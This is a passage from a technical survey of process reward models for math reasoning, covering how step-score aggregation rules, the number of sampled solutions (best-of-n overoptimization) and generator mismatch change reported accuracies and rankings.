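The rule affects results as much as many differences between PRMs do. Under the product rule, the seven older PRMs other than the EurusPRMs have results between 64.2% and 64.9%. Changing the rule changes a typical PRM's result by about 1 point and EurusPRM-Stage1's by 3.7 points. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B ties for first among those seven under the product rule and comes last under the last-step rule.

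The results only partly support the argument about labels. The three PRMs with human or judge-checked labels did worst when only the last step's score was used, as expected. But of the four with plain Monte Carlo labels, only Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd did best under that rule.

The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, which was trained on human labels, differ only in their training data. The human-label PRM scores 0.6 points higher with the product of the step scores and 0.7 points higher with the minimum, but 0.7 points lower with the last step's score. An evaluation that used only one rule could have favored either type of label, depending on the rule.

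Multiple-choice questions account for much of the last step's poor performance. On MMLU STEM, the last step's score did worse than the product for ten of the eleven PRMs. Without that benchmark, three of the four Monte Carlo PRMs did best with the last step, though Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B's margin was less than 0.1 points. The fourth, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, still did better with the product, by 1.2 points.

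On three Chinese benchmarks, using only the last step's score was the worst rule for all four Monte Carlo PRMs. The losses came almost entirely from questions taken from the GaoKao, China's university entrance examination, some of which are multiple choice. The last step of a solution to a multiple-choice question often only names an option, which may be unfamiliar to PRMs trained mostly on problems with numerical answers.

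The best rule also changed with the generator. On solutions from the 72-billion-parameter generator, the last step was not the sole best rule for any of the eleven PRMs. Using the last step instead of the product had raised Skywork-PRM-7B's score by 0.8 points, but with this generator it lowered the score by 1.5 points. The largest gap was again on MMLU STEM, where RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B scored 83.4% with the product and 67.1% with the last step. The rule made almost no difference for the team's own 72-billion-parameter PRM, which averaged 70.7%, 70.7% and 70.6% under the three rules.

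Zhang and colleagues used the product for every PRM in their main comparison, including those for which they recommend the last step. All nine older PRMs score below majority voting under all three rules, but the choice of rule affects the size of the new PRMs' lead over them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beats the best older PRM by 2.7 points under the product and by 2.0 points if each PRM uses its best rule. Under the last-step rule, the lead is 0.5 points, and the new PRM falls just below majority voting.

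### Which rule do the competitors get?

Papers that introduce a new PRM choose the rule in different ways, and the simplest is to use the same rule for every PRM. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* scores every PRM by its last step and reports that its own slightly beats Qwen2.5-Math-PRM on average. On MATH problems in Zhang and colleagues' tables, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scored 87.2% with the last step and 88.0% with the product. The two papers use different generators, so the 0.8-point gap may not carry over, but the rule alone could account for a slight lead.

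A shared rule can also favour a new design in less obvious ways. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained PRMs that read each solution forwards and backwards, so later steps can affect the score of an earlier one. They compared these with ordinary PRMs in 54 configurations. For both kinds, they used the lowest step score as the solution's score, on the grounds that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step.

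The minimum often depends on an early step, which an ordinary PRM has to score without seeing what follows. By the last step, the ordinary PRM has also seen the whole solution, so comparing last-step scores might have shown a smaller advantage. The team lists the product, minimum, maximum and mean as options, but not the last step's score. That score is a natural candidate because all the team's PRMs learned from Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels.

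Other papers use different rules for different models. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean for its own PRMs and most competitors, the minimum for EurusPRM-Stage1 and the sum for EurusPRM-Stage2. If scores are positive, the sum rises with every extra step, so it favours long solutions, whereas the product favours short ones. With solutions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the paper's best PRM averaged 75.9%, compared with 76.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 75.0% for Skywork-PRM-7B. These gaps are no larger than the differences that changing the rule produces in Zhang and colleagues' tables.

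*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores of PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, including its own, and takes the minimum for PRMs with other kinds of scores, citing their original papers. SCAN is among the PRMs whose scores it multiplies, but Ding and colleagues, who developed SCAN, used the minimum in their main experiments.

Another competitor in that comparison, PQM, learns to rank steps by their chance of leading to success. Two papers from the same year combine its step scores differently. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the minimum score, whereas *From Correctness to Utility* uses the last step's score after trying the last step, the mean and the minimum. The second paper explains that PQM predicts success, so its final score reflects the whole solution.

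### Fair and unfair tuning

Using the rule from a competitor's original paper is defensible, but that rule may not be the best one for a new generator or benchmark. Trying several rules and keeping the best is fair if the team does it on problems outside the test and tries the same list of rules for every model. Picking the rule that scores highest on the test itself biases the result upward. If three rules are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the three will look about 0.85 points better than it is, on average. Rules applied to the same solutions share much of their error, so the bias is smaller in practice but still present.

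Zhang and colleagues' tables allow a rough check of how well a rule chosen on one generator's solutions works on another's. On the smaller generator's solutions, picking the best of the three rules for each PRM raises average accuracy by 0.5 points over using the product for all. On the larger generator's solutions, the same choices raise it by less than 0.1 points. The minimum still helped both EurusPRMs by nearly 2 points, so it does seem to suit them better. For the other nine PRMs, the choices lowered accuracy by an average of 0.3 points relative to the product. Both generators were given the same problems, so this tests only whether a choice carries over to another generator.

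The direction of the bias depends on which model's rule was tuned. In *From Correctness to Utility*, the new model scores a complete solution directly, so only the competitors had step scores to combine and a rule to choose. The paper says that it chose the minimum over the mean for its ordinary PRM in preliminary experiments, but it doesn't name a separate set of problems for them. Even if those experiments used test problems, the choice would have helped the competitor. A bigger concern is that the PRM learned from Math-Shepherd's labels, yet the paper names only the mean and the minimum as candidates, so the competitor may have missed a better rule.

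*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* tuned the rule for its own PRM, which learns without step labels or reference answers. In a best-of-8 comparison with three generators, selecting by the last step's score averaged 40.7%, 24.7% and 42.1%, and selecting by the product of the step scores averaged 40.6%, 23.7% and 42.1%. The paper then used the last step in all its selection experiments. Choosing the better of these two rules could have gained at most 1 point with one generator and at most 0.1 points with the other two.

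Some methods work properly only with certain rules. *Grounding the Score* (2026) adjusts the size of each step score from a PRM for problems with images, according to how reliably the PRM could verify what the step says about the image. A rule that only counts good and bad steps would mostly ignore these adjustments, so the paper uses the geometric mean, which responds to them. Of the five rules it compared at best-of-8, the geometric mean was best or nearly best across model sizes and benchmarks.

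Once a PRM has scored the steps, testing another rule takes almost no extra compute, because it only requires arithmetic on the existing scores. A team can therefore report the results for every model under every rule, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes with the rule.

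## What happens to the score as n grows?

A reward model's score depends partly on the number of samples, which is a property of the test. Pass@n never falls as n grows, since extra solutions can't remove a right answer from the pool, but best-of-n accuracy can rise, level off or fall, because the reward model also gets more chances to rank a wrong solution first.

### A maximum searches for mistakes

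A solution's score depends partly on its quality and partly on the reward model's error. The highest-scoring of n solutions tends to be one that the reward model scores much too high, and this tendency strengthens as n grows. The result is overoptimization, where accuracy stalls or falls while the top score keeps rising.

In the simplest case, 0.5% of a generator's solutions to a problem are wrong yet outscore every right one. Best-of-n fails whenever the pool contains at least one of them, which happens with probability

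$$1 - 0.995^n$$

This is 3.9% at n = 8, 27% at n = 64 and 99% at n = 1,000, with the same reward model throughout.

At small n, the benefit of finding a right solution outweighs this risk. Suppose the generator solves the problem 40% of the time, and the reward model ranks all other wrong solutions below every right one. Best-of-n then succeeds when the pool contains a right solution and no overrated one. The probability of this is $0.995^n - 0.595^n$. Accuracy rises from 40% at n = 1 to a peak of 94.7% at n = 9, then falls to 72.6% at n = 64.

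If the generator solves the problem only 5% of the time, the peak comes later, at n = 47, where accuracy is 72.0%. More samples help on harder problems because correct solutions are scarce in a small pool. A benchmark contains both easy and hard problems, so its average accuracy can keep rising after accuracy on the easy ones has started to fall.

### Early measurements

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy with their ORM on GSM8K rose until they drew about 400 solutions per problem, then fell. They suggested that a larger pool was more likely to contain wrong solutions that the ORM would score highly.

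Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then selected replies with a small reward model and scored the chosen replies with the gold one. As selection became stronger, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, they fitted the curve

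$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where R is the gain in gold score, α and β are constants for each reward model, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far selection has moved the output away from what the generator normally writes.

For best-of-n, researchers usually calculate this divergence from n alone. Let q be the share of the generator's solutions that a given solution outscores. For a random solution, q is uniform between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of n solutions, it has density $nq^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

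$$\int_0^1 n q^{n-1} \log\left(n q^{n-1}\right) dq = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of the best-of-n output distribution from the generator's own is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.2 nats at n = 8 and 3.9 at n = 128. This formula is exact only when no two solutions tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. For example, if a generator writes the same top-scoring solution 10% of the time, the divergence can never exceed log 10, or about 2.3, however large n becomes.

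The fitted curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, the gain falls slowly after the peak. If the peak comes at n = 64, 87% of the peak gain remains at n = 1,000, and the gain does not disappear until n is about 890,000. With the invented reward model above, accuracy falls far more steeply, to under 1% at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues averaged a graded score over many prompts, so their curve may not describe how often a final answer is right.

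*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found a plateau where Cobbe and colleagues had found a decline. They drew thousands of solutions per problem, but majority voting and reward models both stopped improving after several hundred. Pass@n kept rising in what *VerifiAgent* (2025) describes as a log-linear pattern, meaning that each doubling of n adds roughly the same amount. Headroom therefore grew while the reward models' accuracy stayed flat, so they recovered a smaller share of it.

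### Why some curves level off and others fall

Rakhsha and colleagues proved what best-of-n accuracy on a single problem approaches as n goes to infinity. If the highest score that a wrong solution can get is above the highest that a right one can get, accuracy goes to 0. If it is below, accuracy goes to 1. If the two are equal, the limit depends on how common right and wrong solutions are near the top. For a threshold x, let TPR(x) and FPR(x) be the shares of right and wrong solutions that score above x, and let c be the value that TPR(x)/FPR(x) approaches as x rises to the highest possible score. With single-sample accuracy p, the limit is

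$$\frac{c\,p}{1 - p + c\,p}$$

This is the earlier formula for accuracy after filtering, with a rising threshold. As n grows, the chosen solution's score moves closer to the top, where only the ratio c between the two acceptance rates matters. With c = 1/α, the formula becomes the limit Agrawal and colleagues derived for a lenient reward model.

On one MMLU-Pro mathematics question, a small Qwen model answered correctly in 30% of single samples, and best-of-n accuracy stayed below 80% even with very large pools. If accuracy levelled off just under 80%, c would be about 9, meaning that a right solution was about nine times as likely as a wrong one to score near the top.

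The limit depends much more on how often the reward model makes extreme errors than on the size of its typical error. In an example from Rakhsha and colleagues, right solutions score 1 and wrong ones score 0, and every score has random noise added from an exponential distribution with mean β. Then c is $e^{1/\beta}$. With p = 0.3, accuracy approaches 76% if β is 0.5 and 54% if β is 1.

Other kinds of noise give different limits. If the noise follows a bell curve, c is infinite and accuracy approaches 100%, however large the typical error. If the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible, c can be 1. When it is, accuracy rises at first but eventually falls back to 30%, the accuracy of a single sample.

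### Why results at small n do not predict results at large n

The ratio c is also the slope of the ROC curve at its starting point. This curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the acceptance threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it is the chance that a random right solution outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that the shape of this curve determines best-of-n accuracy on a problem. Write R(u) for the true positive rate when the false positive rate is u. The accuracy is then

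$$n\,p\int_0^1 R'(u)\,\bigl[1 - p\,R(u) - (1-p)\,u\bigr]^{n-1}\,du$$

The term $p\,R'(u)\,du$ is the probability that a solution is correct and scores at the threshold corresponding to $u$. The bracket is the probability that another solution scores lower, and all $n - 1$ other solutions must score lower. The factor $n$ is there because any of the $n$ solutions could be the top one.

When n is large, the bracket raised to the power n − 1 is close to zero except where very few solutions score above the threshold. The chosen solution typically comes from the top 11% of the generator's solutions when n is 8 and from the top 0.8% when n is 128. A test at n = 8 therefore provides little information about the small part of the curve that determines the result at n = 128.

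Two invented reward models show how misleading a small n can be. Both score solutions from a generator that is correct 40% of the time. Reward model A, described earlier, overrates 0.5% of solutions and otherwise makes no mistakes. Reward model B gives the same high score to all correct solutions and 10% of the wrong ones, and a low score to the rest.

| | Area under ROC curve | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 1,000 |
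|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 99.2% | 40.0% | 94.5% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| Reward model B | 95.0% | 40.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 87.0% |

Reward model A has the larger area under its curve and scores higher at n = 8, but B scores higher from n = 28 onwards. A's curve starts out flat because the solutions A ranks highest are all wrong, whereas B's starts with a slope of 10.

Dorner and colleagues conclude that accuracy with many samples generally cannot be predicted from accuracy with few, and experiments with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH500 support their theory. They also found that rejection sampling, which draws solutions one at a time and returns the first to score above a fixed threshold, makes better use of a given number of samples than best-of-n. With unlimited samples, both methods reach the same accuracy, which depends on the slope of the ROC curve near the origin.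 Their impossibility result allows for any possible ROC curve, so extrapolation may still work for a reward model whose curve is smooth near the origin, although a test at n = 8 cannot confirm that it is.

### What else the theory says about large n

*Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies a similar limit for generated programs, with unit tests as the verifier. A generator keeps writing programs until one passes. Extra attempts raise the chance that something passes, but they don't make a passing program more likely to be correct. Suppose 1% of a generator's programs are correct, and the tests pass all of those and 5% of the incorrect ones. About 17% of passing programs are correct, whether the first pass comes on the third attempt or the hundredth.

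*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also cites that work's findings that a generator's single-sample accuracy is strongly correlated with its false-positive rate and that the best number of attempts is often small. The second finding follows if a wrong program is worse than no program. In the example, a generator that gives up after a few attempts usually returns nothing, while one that continues for 100 attempts nearly always returns a program, which is wrong five times in six.

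Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) assumed in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the reward model's mean squared error is small on the generator's own solutions. They showed that best-of-n can then be optimal with the right n, but only under a strict coverage condition, in which the generator must not give any solution a far smaller probability than an ideal selector would. They also proved that best-of-n overoptimizes when n is too large. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes in its review of such work that under weaker coverage, best-of-n's average reward may not improve with n.

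A small average error in the reward model does little to protect best-of-n, because rare solutions barely affect an average. If a reward model overrates 0.5% of solutions by a full point on a scale from 0 to 1 and scores the rest perfectly, its mean squared error is only 0.005, but best-of-1,000 will still almost always pick an overrated solution. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a form of rejection sampling that relies less on very high scores, and prove that it does not get worse with more samples.

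Scoring each solution more carefully may not solve the problem either. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) had language models choose among 128 of their own candidate solutions and increased the computation they spent on scoring. The rankings varied less between runs, but wrong solutions still scored above right ones. By the paper's extrapolation, consistent bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as this computation grows. Averaging repeated scores removes random errors, but a larger n also makes it more likely that the candidates include a wrong solution the model consistently overrates.

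### Accuracy curves for recent PRMs

In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues report an unusually full set of best-of-n curves, with n from 8 to 128, on MATH500 and on GSM-Plus, a set of 2,400 altered grade-school problems. The table shows results for their ordinary PRMs on solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B. Most of these PRMs learned to classify steps as right or wrong, but the one in the last row learned to rank them, as PQM does.

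| Base model of the PRM | Benchmark | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rho-Math-1B | MATH500 | 21.2 | 20.8 | 17.4 | 15.8 | 17.2 |
| Rho-Math-1B | GSM-Plus | 43.6 | 40.2 | 36.8 | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| Deepseek-Math-7B | MATH500 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 31.6 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Deepseek-Math-7B | GSM-Plus | 55.5 | 54.9 | 54.4 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | 31.6 | 32.8 | 33.4 | 34.0 | 32.2 |
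| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM-Plus | 53.9 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ranking | MATH500 | 32.4 | 35.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 38.6 |

The Rho-based PRM declines on both benchmarks. It loses 4.0 points on MATH500, which is only 20 problems, but 14.1 points on GSM-Plus, which is about 340. The Deepseek-based PRM roughly levels off on MATH500 after n = 16. The ranking PRM improves every time n doubles. It has the same base model, training data and test solutions as the Qwen-based classifier, but the gap between the two on MATH500 grows from only 0.8 points at n = 8 to 6.4 points at n = 128.

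Accuracy fell more often than it rose as n grew. The paper has 54 curves for ordinary PRMs, covering three base models, three training objectives, three generators and two benchmarks. Accuracy was lower at n = 128 than at n = 8 in 37 of them, higher in 16 and equal in one. All 18 curves for Rho-based PRMs fell.

For the Deepseek-based PRMs, all nine curves on GSM-Plus fell, while eight of the nine on MATH500 ended slightly higher and the other was unchanged. GSM-Plus is easier for these generators, so a pool of eight solutions probably contains a correct one more often, and extra samples mainly add chances to pick a wrong one. Scoring each solution by its lowest step score may also have contributed to the fall, because this rule tends to favour short solutions and a larger pool is more likely to include a very short one.

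Selecting with a PRM can even give lower accuracy than picking a solution at random. On MATH500 solutions from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, accuracy with the Rho-based classifier fell from 38.6% at n = 8 to 27.0% at n = 128. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a single-sample accuracy of 43.6% for Llama 3 70B on the same benchmark. If sampling and grading were similar in the two papers, this PRM did worse than a random pick at every n, and the gap widened as n grew.

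### When the lead over voting narrows

A reward model's lead over majority voting can shrink without overoptimization, because voting also improves with n. Zhang and colleagues of the Qwen team tested their PRMs with 8 and with 64 solutions from the same generator. The table shows accuracy for voting and for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on the three benchmarks common to both tests.

| Benchmark | Voting, n = 8 | PRM, n = 8 | PRM's lead | Voting, n = 64 | PRM, n = 64 | PRM's lead |
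|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 44.4 | 47.6 | +3.2 | 51.1 | 51.4 | +0.3 |
| GaoKao 2023 En | 72.5 | 74.5 | +2.0 | 73.8 | 75.8 | +2.0 |
| Minerva Math | 41.2 | 42.6 | +1.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 | −0.8 |

On OlympiadBench, the PRM's accuracy rose by 3.8 points, so it does not appear to have been overoptimized. Voting accuracy rose by 6.7 points, nearly matching the PRM's. Headroom also grew, from 15.2 to 22.4 points, so the share of it that the PRM recovered fell from 21% to about 1%.

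The comparison is only suggestive, because the two pools may come from different sampling settings. On Minerva Math, with eight times as many samples, voting lost 6.6 points, and the team's 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter PRMs and its ORM lost between 5.1 and 8.8. Such a general drop suggests that individual solutions in the larger pool were less accurate, perhaps because the team sampled them at a higher temperature, which makes a generator's output more varied. If so, the sampling may also explain part of the change in the PRM's lead on OlympiadBench.

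A PRM's lead over voting does not always narrow as n grows. On OlympiadBench, the team's 72-billion-parameter PRM led voting by 3.7 points at n = 8 and by 4.2 at n = 64. Lightman and colleagues' PRM still led voting by about 8 points at n = 1,860.

### The choice of n can change the ranking

Accuracy curves can cross as n grows, so a paper that tests only one n may rank two reward models in the opposite order from a paper that tests another. In one comparison on Llama-3-70B-Instruct's solutions to MATH500, Zhang, Gao and colleagues tested two Rho-based classifiers, an ordinary one and a bidirectional PRM. The ordinary classifier was more accurate at n = 8 (38.6% to 37.2%), but the bidirectional PRM was more accurate at n = 128 (36.8% to 27.0%).

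Both the size and the direction of an advantage can depend on n. Across the 18 comparisons with Rho-based PRMs, the bidirectional version led the ordinary PRM by an average of 2.0 points at n = 8 and 6.8 points at n = 128. Its own accuracy fell between n = 8 and n = 128 in all 18 comparisons, so much of its lead at large n comes from declining less than the ordinary PRM.

The paper's main results average accuracy over n = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. An average is harder to manipulate than a single n chosen after the fact, but it can hide large differences in how accuracy changes with n. On the same Llama solutions, ordinary PRMs trained with mean squared error average 41.8% when based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 42.5% when based on Deepseek-Math-7B. Between n = 8 and n = 128, the Qwen-based PRM falls from 44.6% to 38.4%, while the Deepseek-based PRM scores 42.0% at both values. The Qwen-based PRM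 is therefore the better choice for drawing eight solutions, but the Deepseek-based one is better for drawing 128.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the same average. With one generator that reasons at length, a PRM trained on human step labels scored 46.0%, below the single-sample accuracy of 51.6%, so at some n its picks must have been worse than a random choice. The average doesn't show whether the PRM was harmful from the start or helped at n = 8 and then declined steeply. In the first case it might be unsuited to this generator, but in the second it would still be useful with a small pool.

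In the Qwen team's results on OlympiadBench, a 72-billion-parameter ORM beat a PRM of the same size by 1.8 points at n = 8 but lost to it by 1.2 points at n = 64. The overall averages moved the other way, from a slight PRM lead at n = 8 to a 1.3-point ORM lead at n = 64. But the averages at n = 8 and n = 64 cover different benchmarks. The ORM's lead at n = 64 comes from 30 AIME problems, of which it got 11 right and the PRM got 7. Without those problems, the PRM leads by 1.1 points.

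A team can avoid these problems by publishing the whole curve, and it needs only one scored pool to do so. Rank the N solutions to a problem from the lowest score to the highest. The solution at rank k is the top one in a random subset of m solutions if the subset includes it and draws its other m − 1 members from the k − 1 solutions below it. Adding up this probability over the right solutions gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-m accuracy on the problem:

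$$\text{best-of-}m = \sum_{k\,:\,\text{right}} \binom{k-1}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

Rakhsha and colleagues use a similar formula for subsets drawn with replacement. Both require only sorting and arithmetic.

For example, in the invented pool of eight solutions that introduced the selection rules, the three correct solutions rank fourth, fifth and seventh from the bottom, and an overrated wrong solution is at the top.

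| Subset size m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-m (%) | 37.5 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 35.7 | 21.4 | 0 |
| Pass@m (%) | 37.5 | 64.3 | 82.1 | 92.9 | 100 | 100 |

Best-of-m accuracy peaks at m = 2 and is below single-sample accuracy by m = 4, even though a subset of four solutions almost always contains a correct one. Testing this reward model only at n = 8 would not show that it helps when there are two solutions to choose from.

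The estimates become noisier as m approaches N, because the formula averages over many subsets when m is small but uses a single pick per problem when m = N. Rakhsha and colleagues drew 512 solutions per problem, which gave them four separate runs of best-of-128. A team with 128 solutions per problem has only one run at n = 128, where overoptimization is most likely to appear.

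## What if the test solutions come from a different model than the training solutions?

A reward model is trained on labelled solutions from one generator, but in a best-of-n test it often has to rank solutions from another. The new solutions may contain different mistakes, split the reasoning into steps differently, and run longer or shorter. The score then partly measures how closely the test solutions resemble the training ones. The training and test problems can also differ, and Monte Carlo labels depend on the skill of another model, the completer.

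### What a reward model learns from its labelling generator

Suppose the model that generates the training solutions is right in 70% of its short solutions and 40% of its long ones, because it writes at length when it can't solve a problem. A reward model can reduce its training error by scoring short solutions higher. Suppose the test solutions come from a second model that is right in 50% of its short solutions and 60% of its long ones, because its short solutions skip necessary work. Scoring short solutions higher then lowers accuracy, even though the reward model is no worse at checking a step.

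Real training sets differ in length. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares the training data of two RLHFlow PRMs that share a base model. One was trained on solutions from a Mistral model, which averaged 237 tokens, with 47 per step. The other was trained on solutions from a DeepSeek model, which averaged 333 tokens, with 58 per step. When each PRM guided the same generator's search, the generator wrote nearly twice as many tokens with the DeepSeek-trained PRM. In one example, the Mistral-trained PRM gave high scores to short solutions that ended in wrong answers.

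Liu and colleagues suggest that the training lengths caused this bias, though the two datasets may differ in other ways. Search amplifies any such bias because the PRM's selections affect what the generator writes next, whereas in best-of-n the PRM can only select among the lengths already in the pool.

In 2024, Snell and colleagues needed a PRM for PaLM 2 and first tried PRM800K, whose human labels cover solutions from GPT-4. They found the data largely ineffective, because even best-of-n was enough to exploit the PRM's mistakes. They suspected this was because PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's. New human labels would have been expensive, so they instead made Monte Carlo labels from PaLM 2's own continuations.

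They did not test this explanation separately, and their fix changed the kind of label as well as the generator. Other results fit the explanation. Lightman and colleagues' PRM beat voting on solutions from the same model that generated its labelled training solutions, while the Qwen team's PRM, trained on the same human labels, lost to voting on a Qwen model's solutions. This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because the two PRMs also have very different base models.

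### Weak and strong completers

A weak completer often fails to finish a solution that is correct so far, and a strong one can repair a solution that already contains a mistake. The invented cases below use eight continuations per step and hard labels, so one successful continuation is enough to mark a step as correct.

| Completer | Success after a right step | Success after a wrong step | Right steps marked correct | Wrong steps marked correct |
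|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 1% | 57% | 8% |
| Strong | 90% | 30% | nearly 100% | 94% |

With hard labels, the weak completer marks 43% of correct steps as wrong, and the strong one marks almost all wrong steps as correct. Soft labels cause less error here because the correct step still gets the higher label (0.10 against 0.01 with the weak completer, 0.90 against 0.30 with the strong one), and best-of-n only compares solutions to the same problem.

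A weak completer is especially harmful when the test generator is stronger, because the PRM may learn to give low scores to steps that the test generator can build on but the completer couldn't. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason their PRMs gained less with a stronger generator.

Their own labels lie between soft and hard ones. If a share p of continuations succeeds, the label is

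$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\left(1 - p + p\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

where η controls how much credit a few successes earn. As η approaches 0, this becomes the soft label p, and as η grows it approaches the hard label. With one success in 16 continuations, the soft label is 0.06, the new label is 0.17 at η = 2 and 0.72 at η = 10, and the hard label is 1.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the same completer to train separate PRMs for GSM8K and MATH. On GSM8K, the easier benchmark, η = 15 worked best, and on MATH it was 1 or 2. This is only indirect evidence against repaired errors being the main problem, in which case low values of η should work best on easy problems, where the completer succeeds most often. The MATH results at n = 64 vary by up to 3.6 points with no clear pattern, and a high η may also help by reducing noise in the labels. A direct test would have a weak and a strong completer label the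 same solutions, then compare both sets of labels with human ones.

### The same reward models with new generators

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested their reward models on solutions from generators not used in training. They trained one set of reward models on solutions from Mistral-MetaMath-7B and another on solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, each time using the same model as generator and completer. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, with best-of-64 results in the last four columns.

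| Labelling generator | Test generator | Single answer | Entropy-regularized PRM | Hard-label PRM | Soft-label PRM | ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | the same | 29.4 | 41.3 | 40.1 | 39.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 51.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 53.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | the same | 42.8 | 53.5 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 51.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 66.2 | 70.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 | – |

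The entropy-regularized PRM cut the error rate by 17% and 19% with the familiar generators, but by only 12% with each unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar generators are also stronger, which alone can shrink gains, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from mismatch. The paper has no voting baseline, and no pool in its tables has scores from both a familiar and an unfamiliar reward model.

The three PRMs kept the same order in both swaps. On GSM8K, the soft-label and hard-label PRMs switched ranks when the generator changed, but they were never more than 0.6 points apart at n = 64.

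The ORM lost the most when the generator was unfamiliar. On GSM8K, it gained 10.0 points over a single answer with the familiar generator. With the unfamiliar one, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, using the ORM to choose from 64 solutions got one fewer problem right than single answers did. The ORM also overoptimized sooner. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose with every increase in n with the familiar generator, but fell from 55.2% at n = 16 to 53.4% at n = 64 with the unfamiliar one. A test with a small n would have missed this problem, because the ORM tied for first place at n = 4 on the unfamiliar generator's solutions.

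*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports much larger changes in ranking. It tests eight reward models on six generators. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH500, averaged over five values of n, for six of the reward models and four of the generators. CRM is a PRM that estimates where a solution first goes wrong, OVM gives every step the solution's outcome label, and the pseudo-label PRM adds its own confident predictions to the human labels. RSP is the paper's new method.

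| Reward model | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single sample) | 69.0 | 65.8 | 79.2 | 51.6 |
| Ordinary PRM, human labels | 74.6 | 76.0 | 79.9 | 46.0 |
| CRM, human labels | 77.8 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 52.1 |
| OVM | 75.5 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 62.4 |
| Pseudo-label PRM | 69.2 | 65.8 | 80.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 77.1 | 79.9 | 82.4 | 61.0 |
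| RSP | 76.1 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 63.3 |

Three different reward models each lead at least one column, mostly by less than a point, but the reversals with the DeepSeek model are too large to dismiss. The ordinary PRM beat the pseudo-label PRM by 10.2 points on Qwen3-1.7B's solutions but trailed it by 13.9 on the DeepSeek model's. CRM ranked first of eight with Llama 3.3 70B and seventh with the DeepSeek model.

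The ordinary PRM and CRM were trained only on PRM800K, whose annotators stopped at the first error. Their training data therefore included no labelled examples of solutions that go wrong and then recover. Models that reason at length often produce such solutions.

Unfinished solutions may also explain the reversals. The DeepSeek model's single-sample accuracy of 51.6% is suspiciously low, since Liu and colleagues report 92.4% on the same benchmark for an older DeepSeek model of similar size. Perhaps a length limit cut off many solutions before they reached an answer. The tests scored each solution by its last step, which can be correct even if the solution is unfinished. A PRM trained only on step labels might rank such a solution highly, whereas a reward model also trained on outcomes could learn to give lower scores to solutions without an answer. In that case, the PRM's failure would have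 little to do with its ability to find errors.

Two other studies found that rankings held when the generator changed. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained PRMs and ORMs on solutions from GLM models and tested them on solutions from GLM4-9B-chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct. They plotted the results but did not list the numbers. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the PRMs generally beat the ORMs with both generators. On GPQA's science questions, the 9-billion-parameter PRM did poorly with both. The PRMs had step labels only for mathematics, so changing the subject seems to have hurt performance more than changing the generator.

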